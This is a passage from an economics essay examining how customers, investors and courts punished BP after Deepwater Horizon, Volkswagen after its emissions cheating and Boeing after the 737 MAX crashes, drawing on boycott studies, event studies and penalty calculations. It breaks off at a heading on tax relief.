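The result for greener areas is the best evidence from the three cases that some customers will punish a company purely on behalf of others. The result for the Gulf is more ambiguous. People who lived near the coast were more likely to know a fisherman or to own a holiday flat that stood empty that summer, so some of them were victims themselves. They could punish BP by buying less of its petrol, an option most third parties don't have.

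The link with the official flow rate also gave BP a reason to prefer low estimates of the leak. If drivers responded to the published number, the early underestimates probably kept some of them buying from BP. Resources for the Future's *Examining the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, which summarizes the study, reports that the boycott also strengthened in weeks with more news about the spill and faded quickly once the leak had stopped, while oil was still in the marshes.

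That quick fading is hard to reconcile with the fleet-card sales, which stayed down until December. The two studies measured different things, and fleet customers may be slower to return because a manager who has told drivers to avoid BP has to remember to withdraw the instruction, while a commuter can go back without making a deliberate decision. In both studies, the reaction was strongest while the spill dominated the news. Google searches for "oil spill" peaked on 4 June, close to the worst months for BP's margins and sales.

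### What advertising did to the boycott

From 2000 to 2008 BP ran a campaign called "Beyond Petroleum", with a new green and yellow sun logo and advertisements about cleaner energy. By 2008 a third of Americans surveyed thought of BP as a green brand. Barrage and colleagues found that margins fell less after the spill in places where BP had advertised more, which suggests that the campaign reduced people's anger rather than adding to it.

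BP may have advertised most where people already liked it, which would produce the same pattern even if the advertisements had no effect. To deal with this, the researchers counted elections for mayor, governor and senator in each metropolitan area during the campaign. Political advertisements crowd out commercial ones, and the law fixes election dates, so areas with more elections saw fewer BP advertisements for reasons unrelated to local opinion of BP. Using only these differences, the researchers estimated that an extra $3.6 million of advertising in an area reduced the fall in margins by 1.44 cents a gallon, which is nearly the whole effect of the spill. They did not find that advertising protected fleet-card sales.

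The protection appeared to be stronger in areas with more hybrid cars and more support for environmental groups, so BP's claims seem to have worked best on the people most likely to join a boycott. In *Beyond reproach* (American Economic Association, 2020), Chyn suggests that advertising persuades customers to see a disaster as an accident or bad luck. Whatever the reason, BP had reduced its punishment years in advance by spending on its image, which did not make its wells safer. If customers were the only check on oil companies, a company might gain more from advertising than from a more careful pressure test.

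### Volkswagen's used cars

Most studies of how Volkswagen's customers reacted use the second-hand market, so they cannot show a boycott in the usual sense. Someone who buys a used Golf pays its previous owner, not Volkswagen. Low resale values do eventually hurt a carmaker, because people pay less for a new car that will lose its value quickly, but they hurt owners first, many of whom had bought their cars because Volkswagen falsely said the cars were clean.

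*Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (Strittmatter and Lechner, 2019) uses 1.1 million advertisements that appeared on a large website in Germany between August 2015 and April 2016. It compares Volkswagen's diesels with those of eight other makers before and after the scandal, matching cars of similar age, mileage and type. Across all of Volkswagen's diesels, asking prices did not change significantly.

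That average combines a fall for some cars with a rise for others. The cars with the illegal software had all been approved under a European standard called Euro 5. From the second to the seventh month after the news, sellers of Volkswagen's Euro 5 diesels asked about €260 to €610 less than they otherwise would have. The average car in the sample was advertised at about €16,700. Sellers of Volkswagen diesels that met the newer Euro 6 standard, which supposedly had no cheating software, asked for more. Buyers who wanted nothing to do with Volkswagen would have avoided both. These are asking prices, though, and the researchers could not see what buyers paid.

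Strittmatter and Lechner also found more of the suspect diesels for sale. The increase came from professional dealers, mostly those who offered no warranty, while the share of Volkswagen diesels among private sellers' cars fell. Strittmatter and Lechner suggest that owners who cared about the environment were selling to people who cared less. Such owners may have traded their cars in to the dealers, but the dealers may equally have got the cars from leasing customers who preferred to hand back a car that had lost value.

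Ater and Yoseph (2022), in *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market*, examined 60,900 sales of used diesels in Israel in the year before and the year after the scandal, along with 11,648 online listings. Sales of the manipulated cars rose slightly, from 230 to 243 a month, but sales of other makers' diesels rose from 1,931 to 2,587. After adjusting for differences between brands and months, they estimated that the scandal reduced sales of the manipulated cars by 18%. Asking prices fell by 6% relative to other makers' cars, and both effects lasted through most or all of the following year.

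Almost all of the missing sales were by private sellers, while sales by companies, leasing firms and dealers hardly changed. Ater and Yoseph think buyers had begun to worry about the quality of the cars. A buyer who cannot judge a car's condition will offer less for it, and an owner who knows it runs well will keep it rather than sell at that price, so fewer cars change hands. A dealer can reassure the buyer with a warranty. But a warranty would not win over someone who refused to drive a polluting car, so if pollution had put buyers off, dealers' sales should have fallen too. Ater and Yoseph also note that dealers may have been under more pressure to sell, since a private owner can keep driving an unsold car while a dealer earns nothing from it.

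### Pollution or deceit?

Other evidence suggests that buyers were mostly protecting themselves. In *Product-Harm Crises and Spillover Effects*, Che, Katayama and Lee (2023) studied American eBay auctions, which record what buyers actually offered. They focused on Volkswagens that the regulator had not accused, including petrol cars, and found that prices fell for these too. The petrol cars had no diesel defeat device, so their emissions cannot explain the lower offers. Buyers may have wondered what else Volkswagen had lied about, or may no longer have wanted to be seen in its cars.

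Buyers also became suspicious of companies that had not been involved. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the scandal reduced the value American buyers placed on cars from other German makers, such as BMW and Mercedes-Benz, by an average of $2,057. It also estimates that those makers' annual sales were 34.6% lower than they would have been without the scandal. The sales figure depends on a model of how buyers choose between cars, so it is less certain than a count of cars sold. The BMW in the road tests that exposed Volkswagen had mostly kept within the emissions limit, but if buyers punish BMW for what Volkswagen did, BMW gains less from its own honesty.

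Ater and Yoseph mention a study by Robert Hammond of the cars Toyota recalled in 2009 and 2010 because they might accelerate without warning. It found no significant effect on the cars' resale value. That fault could have killed the driver, while Volkswagen's software put the driver in no special danger. Two cases in different countries prove little, but they fit the idea that buyers forgive a dangerous mistake more easily than a lie. They also weaken the claim that buyers respond only to their own safety.

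Some buyers surely cared about the air. Jiao (2025) found that auction prices of used Volkswagens rose by 13.5% after the announcement of a plan for the company to invest in electric vehicles, an investment a court had ordered as part of its punishment. Buyers seem to have given Volkswagen credit for an investment it was forced to make. But the announcement may also have reassured them that the company would survive and keep supporting its cars. Volkswagen was also buying back diesels in the same period, which left fewer for sale.

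Volkswagen's new-car sales show little sign that customers punished it for long. The group delivered about 9.9 million vehicles in 2015, 10.3 million in 2016 and almost 11 million in 2019, and in 2016 it overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. Many of the buyers lived in China, where Volkswagen sold very few diesels and the scandal barely affected anyone. In the United States, sales of the Volkswagen brand fell from about 349,000 in 2015 to 323,000 in 2016, then recovered to about 340,000 in 2017. Volkswagen had stopped selling new diesels there, and diesels had made up roughly a fifth of the brand's American sales, so losing them could account for the whole fall. The group might still have grown faster without the scandal.

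Dealers had a harder time. In Germany, customers can often return a leased car to the dealer at the end of the contract, and the dealer then has to sell it. Clean Energy Wire, summarising a report in *manager magazin*, says some dealers' returned diesels were worth up to 30% less than when the contracts began, and that the scandal contributed to many bankruptcies. Like BP's station owners, these dealers had invested in a brand and could not easily drop it when its owner misbehaved.

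### Boeing's airlines and their passengers

Customers had a far stronger motive to avoid the 737 MAX than to avoid BP's petrol or Volkswagen's diesel cars, because they could die on it. But the American regulator grounded the plane for 20 months from March 2019, so American passengers had no chance to refuse to board it during that time. *The New York Times* reported in December 2019 that 40% of regular flyers in Boeing's own research said they would be unwilling to fly on it.

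Survey answers are a poor guide to what people do when the other flight costs more or leaves at five in the morning. Many travellers never check the type of aircraft, and an airline can change it at the last minute. The MAX also returned to service in the United States in late 2020, when few people were flying because of the pandemic, so any effect of fear on bookings would have been nearly impossible to detect.

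A later accident gives better evidence. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but regulators grounded that version of the plane for about three weeks. Alaska told investors that some customers had booked with other airlines as a result, but that February and March had still gone better than it had expected before the accident. Some passengers avoided the plane, but too few, or for too short a time, to pull those two months below the airline's expectations. More customers might have booked elsewhere if people had died.

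A few airlines turned away from Boeing after the crashes. In March 2019 the Indonesian carrier Garuda said it wanted to cancel 49 planes because its passengers had lost trust in the MAX. That July the Saudi budget airline flyadeal dropped a provisional order for up to 50 and chose Airbus instead. In 2020 customers cancelled more than 600 orders for the MAX, but by then the pandemic had left airlines with more planes than they could fill. Contracts commonly let a buyer withdraw without penalty if delivery was more than a year late, and the grounding had delayed many planes that long. Airlines that no longer wanted any new aircraft could therefore cancel for free, so the number of cancellations doesn't show how many buyers thought the MAX was unsafe.

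Other airlines saw a chance to buy cheaply. The owner of British Airways signed a letter of intent for 200 of the planes in June 2019, three months after the second crash, but in 2022 it ordered only 50. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020, two weeks after the American regulator lifted the grounding.

### The queue at Airbus

Airlines had little choice, because only Boeing and Airbus make large numbers of planes of this size, and both have long waiting lists. At the end of 2018, Airbus had 7,577 aircraft on order and had delivered 800 that year. At that rate it would need about nine and a half years to clear the list. An airline that left Boeing would lose its place on Boeing's list and join the end of Airbus's, while its rivals went on receiving new planes that burned less fuel. It would also have to retrain pilots and mechanics and buy different spare parts. Southwest flew only 737s,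 so these changes would have affected its whole operation.

Boeing lost deliveries much more than it lost customers. It delivered 806 airliners in 2018, 380 in 2019 and 157 in 2020. Airbus delivered more planes than Boeing in every year from 2019 to 2025, and some of that lead must come from customers who switched. But Boeing had about 5,900 airliners on order before the grounding and more than 6,100 at the start of 2026. In 2025 it won 1,173 orders after cancellations, compared with 889 for Airbus. For most of the years between the grounding and 2026, Boeing's main difficulty was building planes, and it had more willing buyers than it could supply.

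Boeing might have lost more customers if Airbus had been able to expand production quickly and shorten the waiting lists. But engines and other parts were scarce, and a new assembly line takes years to set up. Airlines also had a reason to want Boeing to recover, because a single supplier could charge them much higher prices.

### Paying the airlines

Airlines punished Boeing mainly by demanding compensation. They had bought planes that they could not fly or that Boeing had not delivered, so they had to cancel flights or keep older aircraft in service. Southwest estimated that the grounding reduced its operating income by $828 million in 2019. In its accounts for that year, Boeing recorded $8.3 billion for compensation to customers, which it would provide over several years as cash, discounts and other benefits. The 2021 criminal settlement also included money for airlines, but Boeing could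 count what it had already paid them toward that amount.

These payments were large enough to matter to any company, but their size depended on how many planes were grounded and for how long, because the airlines were claiming for interrupted business. If engineers had found the MCAS fault on the ground and regulators had stopped the same planes for the same 20 months, the airlines would have had much the same claim even if no one had died. Other airlines would have had nothing to claim for after a crash that killed as many people but led to no grounding. Boeing's smaller initial payment to Alaska Airlines, about $160 million, likewise matched the profit the airline said it had lost in the quarter.

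Some of the compensation even gave customers a reason to stay with Boeing. Southwest treated its settlement for 2019 as a reduction in the price of its aircraft, including ones it had yet to receive. It would get the discount on those only if it took delivery of them.

### When buyers do punish

Customers are most likely to punish a company when they can get something as good elsewhere, distrust what it sells, and keep thinking about what it did. These conditions rarely occurred together. Airlines had good reason to worry about the MAX but would have had to wait years for a replacement. Buyers of used diesels could choose from many other makes. They would also own the car for years, so what Volkswagen had done to it still mattered to them after the news coverage faded. The discount in Israel lasted through most of the following year.

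When a company harms only strangers, its customers usually feel no such distrust, so how much they punish it depends on how easily they can switch and how long they stay angry. BP's customers could switch to another station very easily, and for one summer they could watch the oil pouring out on live television. Yet even in the worst month, BP stations kept more than 90% of the fleet-card sales they would have had without the spill.

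## What happened to the share prices

BP's shares closed in New York at $60.48 on 20 April 2010, a few hours before the rig exploded. Around midday on 25 June they were trading at $27.69, and the Associated Press (2010) put the loss in the company's value at $102.63 billion. The fall mostly reflected investors' guesses about what BP would have to pay for the clean-up, fines and damages. A boycott that cost American petrol stations a few cents a gallon could not explain a loss of that size. The fall in value and BP's later payments are therefore largely the same money, and adding them together counts it twice.

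### BP's slide

BP's shares fell slowly at first. By 30 April the company had lost about $25 billion, or 12% of its value, according to Capelle-Blancard and Laguna in *How does the stock market respond to petrochemical disasters?* That was already unusual, because their earlier study of explosions at chemical plants and refineries, summarized by McGuire and colleagues, had found an average fall of 1.3% over two days and a further 12% over six months.

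*How Much Did The Gulf Oil Spill Actually Cost British Petroleum Shareholders?* (Boudreaux, Rao and colleagues, 2013) compared BP's daily returns with those of an index of American oil companies. The abnormal loss was 38% over the first 34 trading days, up to 7 June. A second method, which predicted BP's returns from those of the whole market and from the usual differences in returns between types of company, gave 41%.

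BP's abnormal return stood out on two days. It was −8.2% on 29 April, when the official estimate of the leak rose from 1,000 to 5,000 barrels a day, and −12.1% on 1 June. An attempt to plug the well had failed over the preceding weekend, and shortly before trading closed on 1 June the US Attorney General announced a criminal investigation (Hargreaves 2010, *BP's $70 billion whipping*). The news on both days raised the likely legal bill, because the federal fine for a spill depends on the number of barrels and gross negligence roughly quadruples the maximum rate. A bigger leak might also have angered more customers, but investors could estimate the fine much more reliably than customers' reactions.

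Boudreaux and colleagues take the length of the slide as a sign that investors didn't react fully to the news, because a share price should adjust almost at once. But new bad news kept arriving for weeks. By mid-June the official estimate of the leak had reached 60,000 barrels a day, and nobody in April could have known when BP would stop it.

After 7 June, BP's shares stopped falling relative to the oil index, and by mid-October they had recovered about 11 percentage points. They then lost some of that gain. In early April 2011, almost a year after the explosion, BP's cumulative abnormal return was still −33%.

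### Subtracting BP's bill

Engelen (2018), in *Did BP Pay a Reputational Penalty for the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill?*, asks whether clean-up costs and legal penalties can explain the loss. Engelen's earlier article in Dutch, *De koersimpact van catastrofaal wangedrag van bedrijven* (2017), sets out the calculation for 20 April to 9 August 2010, using cost estimates that experts made that summer. By 9 August, BP had stopped the leak and its shares had risen to about $40.

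| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Fall in BP's value | 65 |
| Less: general fall in share prices | 4.5 |
| Less: capping the well and cleaning up | 10.5 |
| Less: expected fines | 17 |
| Less: expected damages | 10 |
| Unexplained | 23 |

If those estimates matched what investors expected, 35% of the fall was reputational loss. That would contradict the finding of Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly that polluters lose little or no reputation. Engelen points out that their study left out the *Exxon Valdez*, the tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, so its finding may not apply to the largest disasters. Investors may also have started to care more about pollution since 2000, when the study's sample ended.

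The weak point is the 2010 cost estimates, which varied widely. BP expected to pay about $32 billion. The bank Credit Suisse thought the total could reach $37 billion, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Economic Impact of BP Oil Leak Continues to Climb* (2010), and the brokerage Raymond James put it at $63 billion. The Irish Times' *BP leaking cash as oil spill harms reputation* attributes much of the disagreement to different assumptions about the size of the spill. An analyst at JP Morgan assumed about 1.9 million barrels, while Raymond James assumed 5.3 million and based its cost per barrel on what Exxon had paid after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The judge later put the figure at 3.19 million barrels.

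After removing the general fall in share prices, $60.5 billion is left to explain:

| If investors expected BP to pay | Reputational loss |
|---|---|
| $32 billion | $28.5 billion |
| $37.5 billion | $23 billion |
| $63 billion | none |

Reputational damage could therefore account for almost half of BP's loss or none of it. Engelen leans towards none, because BP's own estimate of the bill kept rising and reached $61.6 billion in 2016, almost exactly what the share price had implied six years earlier. On this view, investors had judged the bill more accurately than the experts, who were too optimistic. Engelen also allows that investors may simply have panicked. Most analysts thought so at the time, and told Hargreaves on 1 June that the selling was overdone.

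The fall in BP's market value matches the final bill less closely than it appears to. Tax relief reduced the cost to shareholders to about $44 billion, and BP agreed to pay some of the money over many years, which cost them less than paying it all immediately. An investor who had foreseen the final bill perfectly would therefore have expected the company's value to fall by $44 billion at most, which leaves at least $16.5 billion unexplained. That remainder isn't necessarily lost reputation, because in the summer of 2010 investors also had to allow for much worse outcomes than the one that occurred, including bankruptcy.

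The size of the unexplained loss depends as much on the date chosen as on the estimate. On 25 June, when the loss exceeded $100 billion, even Raymond James's figure would have left almost $40 billion unexplained, before allowing for the general fall in share prices.

Lenders became nervous too. When BP's shares fell on 1 June, the price of insurance against BP failing to repay its debts rose sharply, according to TradeArabia. Two weeks later the rating agency Fitch cut BP's credit rating by six steps, from AA to BBB. The downgrade made borrowing more expensive. That would normally count as a reputational loss, but BP's lenders mainly feared that the legal bill would leave too little money to repay them, and they would have had little reason to charge more without the prospect of that bill.

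### A damaged brand

People's opinion of BP fell much further than their purchases did. McGuire and colleagues used YouGov surveys that ask about a brand's quality and value, people's general impression of it and whether they would work for the company. Subtracting negative answers from positive ones gives a score between −100 and +100. To estimate what BP's score would have been without the spill, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other brands whose scores had moved like BP's before April 2010. Shell made up 76% of the mix.

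BP's score fell by more than 50 points relative to the mix. It regained almost half of that within 18 months, but was still about 15 points lower at the end of 2017. Shell's heavy weight in the mix would be a problem if the spill had also changed people's view of Shell, but a separate control for Shell, built without any oil companies, showed no sign of such a change. The spill clearly damaged BP's brand, yet at the worst point for its petrol stations, fleet customers bought only 7.5% less than they otherwise would have. Many people who told a pollster they disliked BP evidently kept buying its petrol.

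McGuire and colleagues then looked for the same lasting damage in BP's share returns up to 2017 and found no statistically significant effect in the first two years or the five after that. They conclude that financial markets bounce back rather quickly, but their evidence doesn't support this.

For the share returns, the researchers built the synthetic control from a mix of 187 large companies listed in America, across many industries. They repeated the comparison for each of the 187, as if each had suffered a disaster in April 2010. BP's divergence from its control ranked 90th in the first two years and 37th in the later period. It needed to rank in the top nine to pass the usual test. But a single company's returns drift far from any prediction over several years, because of takeovers, new products and changes in the prices of what it sells. The test also counts drift in either direction,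 so a company whose shares had soared could outrank BP. The test therefore shows that BP's divergence was not extraordinary among large companies, but the disaster could still have been very costly.

Their second test gives an idea of how much could be hidden. BP's abnormal return was on average 1.13 percentage points a month lower in the two years after the spill than before it:

1.13 × 24 months = about 27%

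BP was worth $183 billion before the spill, so the estimated loss is almost $50 billion. McGuire and colleagues acknowledge that some readers would consider such a loss economically important. But monthly returns vary so much that the data are compatible with anything from the loss of BP's entire value to a large gain.

A simpler difficulty is that normal returns from 2012 to 2017 are what one would expect if BP's loss was permanent. A return measures the change in a share's price, so a share that loses a third of its value in ten weeks and never recovers has normal returns from the eleventh week onwards. When the researchers added up BP's abnormal returns and compared them with those of Shell, Chevron and ExxonMobil, they found that BP had not made up its initial fall.

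They also found no significant effect on the shares of other oil companies. *The BP Oil Spill* (2017) studied the companies that operated in US waters and did find losses. It suggests that investors expected stricter regulation and thought similar accidents more likely. These companies had more to lose than the industry as a whole because the government had suspended deep-water drilling in response to the spill.

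### Volkswagen

Volkswagen publicly admitted its cheating on Sunday 20 September 2015. Barth, Eckert and colleagues (2021), in *Spillover Effects from the Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*, measured the reaction from the next morning. Volkswagen has two classes of shares, ordinary shares with votes and preference shares without them. These are the cumulative abnormal returns:

| Trading days | Ordinary shares | Preference shares | Bonds |
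|---|---|---|---|
| First day | −17.2% | −18.9% | −2.1% |
| First 2 days | −28.7% | −33.8% | −5.6% |
| First 11 days | −42.6% | −52.2% | −7.6% |
| First 16 days | −17.0% | −36.9% | −6.1% |

In the first six trading days after the scandal broke, Volkswagen lost €27.4 billion of its market value, and movements in the wider market explained almost none of the loss. The ordinary shares then recovered more than half of their loss within a week. Three owners held almost nine-tenths of these shares, so few were traded and the price could swing sharply. The preference shares are probably a better guide to the scandal's effect. They didn't return to their pre-scandal price until late 2017, and by then German shares in general had risen by about 30%.

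Barth and colleagues estimate that Volkswagen's reputational loss was up to five times its direct loss. They took the direct loss to be the €6.5 billion that Volkswagen set aside on 22 September, or 8.45% of its value, and treated any further abnormal fall as reputational loss. But the €6.5 billion was for repairing cars and winning back customers, and did not cover fines. Bruegel's *The impact of Volkswagen on the automobile stock market* noted that month that newspapers were already reporting that fines could reach $18 billion, or about €16 billion. The full fine and the €6.5 billion together would account for €22.5 billion of the €25.9 billion abnormal loss. Few investors can have expected the maximum fine, but they must have expected some fine. The scandal eventually cost Volkswagen over €30 billion, more than the entire abnormal loss.

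The "five times" figure also applies to the preference shares near their lowest point. For the ordinary shares after 16 days, the same method gives a reputational loss that is about equal to the direct loss and no longer statistically significant. Theory predicts a substantial reputational loss because Volkswagen had deceived its customers, and its share price is consistent with such a loss but doesn't show that one occurred.

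The timing suggests that investors were watching the regulators. The road tests that exposed the Volkswagens appeared in May 2014, yet the shares did not fall abnormally in the three weeks before the company's admission. Investors reacted when the Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law, sixteen months after the test results came out. UC Davis' *Volkswagen Scandal Is a Game Changer for Financial Markets* describes work by Griffin and Lont on why investors had missed the fraud despite so much credible information.

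The fall in the price of Volkswagen's bonds matters because when a company's existing bonds lose value, it has to offer a higher interest rate on new ones. Like other large carmakers, Volkswagen borrows heavily to finance its customers' purchases, so higher rates make its cars harder to sell.

Shares in five of Volkswagen's European rivals, including Daimler, BMW and Renault, also fell by an average of 12.9% over six trading days, though they had recovered by the sixteenth. Carmakers outside Europe showed no significant loss. Over those six days, the abnormal losses of rivals and suppliers around the world totalled €30.9 billion, more than Volkswagen's own. Some of these losses reflected well-founded suspicion, since most large carmakers later had to answer questions about their own emissions.

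### Boeing before and after the pandemic

Boeing's shares fell by almost 7% on the day of the Lion Air crash in October 2018. They soon recovered, and by 1 March 2019 they stood at a record high, more than a fifth above their price before the crash. By then pilots and regulators knew that MCAS had been involved.

The second crash killed fewer people than the first but hurt Boeing's shares much more. They fell 11% in two days as one government after another grounded the plane, the biggest two-day drop in almost a decade (Jasper and Johnsson, 2019). RepRisk's *Boeing* (2019) puts the loss at nearly $25 billion. Witting (2020), a master's thesis on both crashes, found negative reactions among manufacturers and airlines. Two crashes in five months pointed to a design fault, and the grounding cut off income from the plane. Investors appear to have responded to these problems rather than to the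 number of deaths.

Boeing's loss is easiest to judge between the second crash and the end of 2019, before the pandemic. Its shares fell by 23%, or about $55 billion, while the American market rose by about 18%. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion in compensation to airlines and extra production costs. This leaves over $35 billion unexplained, a larger share of the fall than in Engelen's calculation for BP. One would expect a larger share when a company harms people who depend on its product, but the calculation is rough. Investors may also have expected the grounding to last longer than Boeing said it would, which it did.

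From February 2020, the effect of the crashes on Boeing's share price can't be separated from the effect of the pandemic. Boeing's shares lost more than 70% in about five weeks as air travel collapsed, while Airbus, which had no grounded fleet, lost about 60%. Boeing had doubled its debt during 2019 and entered the pandemic weaker, so the two shocks compounded each other and the difference between the two companies' losses doesn't measure what the crashes cost.

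A third period began in January 2024, when a panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines plane. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examines eight incidents from the first half of 2024, none of them fatal. Boeing's shares fell significantly around the dates of the incidents, while those of Airbus and the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer rose. Airline shares as a group showed no significant reaction, but those of airlines with many Boeing aircraft fell.

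The gains at Airbus and Embraer suggest that investors expected Boeing's rivals to benefit, whereas European carmakers' shares fell in 2015. But regulators limited Boeing's production of the 737 MAX in the same months, and in May prosecutors said that the company had broken its 2021 agreement with them. It is hard to tell from an event study whether investors were worried about customers, regulators or prosecutors, because all three were reacting to the same accident.

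### Who bore the losses

When a company's share price falls, whoever owns the shares at the time loses money. In April 2010 BP's shareholders were mostly pension funds, insurers and ordinary savers, about 40% of them in Britain and a similar proportion in America. People whose pension funds held BP shares had no say over the cement in the Macondo well. BP had been paying about a seventh of all the dividends from Britain's hundred largest listed companies, and in June it cancelled its dividend for the rest of the year.

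There is still a case for making owners pay, because they profit when a company saves money on safety, and together they can replace its directors. But shares change hands constantly. Someone who owned BP while it was cutting costs and sold in March 2010 kept the benefit, and the buyer took the loss. Volkswagen's preference shareholders had even less control, because they had no votes. Damodaran (2015) noted in October 2015 that the ordinary shares, which used to cost the same as the preference shares, had become about 8% more expensive. The preference shareholders had therefore lost proportionately more than the families and the state government that controlled the company.

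A falling share price hurts managers through the shares they own, the bonuses tied to it and the risk of dismissal. All three chief executives lost their jobs. BP announced in July 2010 that Tony Hayward would leave, with a year's salary of just over £1 million and a pension of about £600,000 a year. Martin Winterkorn resigned from Volkswagen within days of the admission and kept a pension worth more than €28 million. Boeing dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the second crash. He received no severance pay and forfeited shares worth about $14.6 million, but left with pension benefits and shares worth about $62 million.

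These men lost much of their public standing and positions they had worked towards for decades, which may have hurt more than the money. But each remained rich after a disaster that cost shareholders tens of billions. Volkswagen later sought damages from its former managers. In 2021 Winterkorn agreed to pay the company €11.2 million for failing to investigate the engines properly, and the insurers that covered its executives paid about €270 million.

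The share price probably mattered least to the people who made the harmful decisions, such as the supervisors on BP's rig and in Volkswagen's engine department. They worked to deadlines and budgets, and few of them probably owned enough stock for the prospect of a fall in its price to change what they did.

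## Civil fines, damages and orders to stop

Investors who sold BP's shares in the summer of 2010 were mostly guessing how large its legal bill would be. BP and the American authorities took almost six years to settle the largest part of it, and BP will be paying until the early 2030s. Most of the money is damages, which repay people, businesses or governments for what they lost. A smaller part is a civil penalty, which punishes a violation and goes to the government. The government needs less proof to win a civil penalty than a criminal conviction. Regulators can also order a company to stop drilling or selling, or ground its planes. The grounding of its planes cost Boeing far more than any fine.

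### The price of a barrel

Under the Clean Water Act, the maximum penalty for an oil spill comes from a multiplication:

maximum penalty = barrels spilled × rate per barrel

In 1990 Congress set the maximum civil penalty at $1,000 per barrel of oil spilled, or $3,000 for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later raised these limits to $1,100 and $4,300 to keep up with inflation. BP argued that the agency had no power to do so. Winning that argument would have cut its maximum penalty by about $4.1 billion, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) upheld the increase.

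Judge Carl Barbier heard the case in New Orleans without a jury. In 2014 he found that the spill resulted from BP's gross negligence and wilful misconduct. He found the two main contractors only negligent, and assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

The number of barrels was harder to establish because the well had no meter. The court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law, Phase Two Trial* (2015) explains that experts had to estimate it from data on the reservoir. One method uses the amount of oil connected to the well, the drop in pressure during the spill, and the compressibility of the rock and fluids. A BP expert used a low value for the rock's compressibility and calculated that 3.26 million barrels had escaped. The government's lawyers objected that BP had used a value almost twice as high during the spill. They added that the low value came from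 tests on only three rock samples, and that many of the other samples had been too fragile to test. The government's experts estimated that about 5 million barrels had escaped.

Barbier thought that each side had exposed the weaknesses in the other's evidence, and settled on 4 million. Both sides agreed to subtract 810,000 barrels that BP had collected before the oil touched the sea, which left 3.19 million. These are the maximum penalties that each count would have allowed:

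| Barrels spilled | At $1,100 | At $4,300 (gross negligence) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.45 million (BP) | $2.7 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 3.19 million (the court) | $3.5 billion | $13.7 billion |
| 4.19 million (the government) | $4.6 billion | $18.0 billion |

The finding of gross negligence added $10.2 billion to the maximum fine, more than was at stake in the entire dispute over how many barrels had spilled. Investors had feared a higher count, and Insurance Journal (2015) reported that BP's American shares rose by about 1% after the ruling on the size of the spill.

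To set the actual penalty, Barbier also had to weigh BP's past record, any money it had saved by the violation, its efforts to limit the damage, other penalties for the same spill, and the fine's effect on the company. He heard evidence on these points in early 2015 but never ruled on them, because BP settled. It agreed to pay $5.5 billion, or about $1,724 a barrel, which was 40% of the maximum. BP was still appealing against the finding of gross negligence, and winning would have cut the maximum to $3.5 billion, so the government may have done well to get $5.5 billion.

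The penalty for Anadarko, one of BP's partners, shows how much discretion a judge has. Anadarko owned a quarter of the well but did not run it. *In re Oil Spill by the Oil Rig "Deepwater Horizon"* calculates Anadarko's maximum penalty at about $3.5 billion. According to the EPA's *Deepwater Horizon* page, Judge Barbier ordered it to pay $159.5 million, which comes to $50 a barrel. The same page lists civil settlements of $1 billion with Transocean and $90 million with MOEX, another part-owner.

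### Paying for the damage

The penalty was about a quarter of what BP agreed to pay the federal, state and local governments in 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. and Five Gulf States Reach Historic Settlement with BP* breaks down the total.

| Part of the settlement | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Clean Water Act penalty | 5.5 |
| Damage to natural resources | 8.1 |
| Natural damage discovered later | up to 0.7 |
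| Economic losses of the five Gulf states | 4.9 |
| Economic losses of local governments | up to 1.0 |
| Other claims, including the cost of assessing the damage | 0.6 |
| Total | 20.8 |

BP had announced almost the same terms that July as an $18.7 billion settlement, and people still cite both figures. The items in the department's *Fact Sheet on Agreement in Principle with BP* already add up to $20.8 billion, so the two totals differ mostly in what they include.

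BP's $8.1 billion payment for natural resources covers harm to things nobody owns, such as wild dolphins and public marshes. Because no owner can sue over them, American law lets federal and state agencies act as trustees and claim the cost of restoring them, along with the value of the public's lost use. The trustees must spend the money on projects such as rebuilding wetlands. The payment may still be less than the public's loss. Richard Bishop and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2017, from a national survey, that American households would together have paid at least $17.2 billion to prevent the same injuries.

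Fishermen, hotels and other businesses claimed separately. In June 2010, under pressure from the Obama administration, BP set up a $20 billion compensation fund (Claims Journal, *BP Tells Court It Waives $75 Million Limit on Oil Spill Liability*, 2010). In 2012 it agreed to a class settlement, which covered a whole group of claimants, and expected it to cost about $7.8 billion. The settlement did not cap the total for most economic losses. It calculated a business's loss by comparing its income before and after the spill, and many businesses did not have to offer further proof that the oil had caused the drop in income. BP complained that it was paying for losses unrelated to the spill, but the courts held it to the agreement. In early 2016 BP still faced more than 85,000 valid claimants outside the settlement.

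BP might have paid these businesses much less. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Oil Pollution Act made the company responsible for an offshore spill pay all clean-up costs, but limited its liability for damages to $75 million. That October, BP (2010) told the court it was waiving the limit, while denying gross negligence. By then it had paid claims worth many times $75 million.

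In hindsight, BP gave up very little, because the limit doesn't apply when gross negligence or a breach of certain federal rules causes a spill, and the court later found gross negligence. But the fishermen could not have known that in 2010. A company that had spilled as much oil through ordinary carelessness, without breaking those rules, could have left all the private victims to share $75 million. The government raised the limit to about $134 million in 2014, which would still cover only a tiny part of such losses.

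The court also considered punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish and deter. Barbier found that BP's reckless conduct deserved them, but earlier decisions of the regional appeals court did not allow them in these circumstances. BP would have been liable for them under the rules of the appeals courts that cover New England and the West Coast. The same conduct off California could therefore have cost BP much more, even if it did no more harm.

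### Tax relief and slow payment

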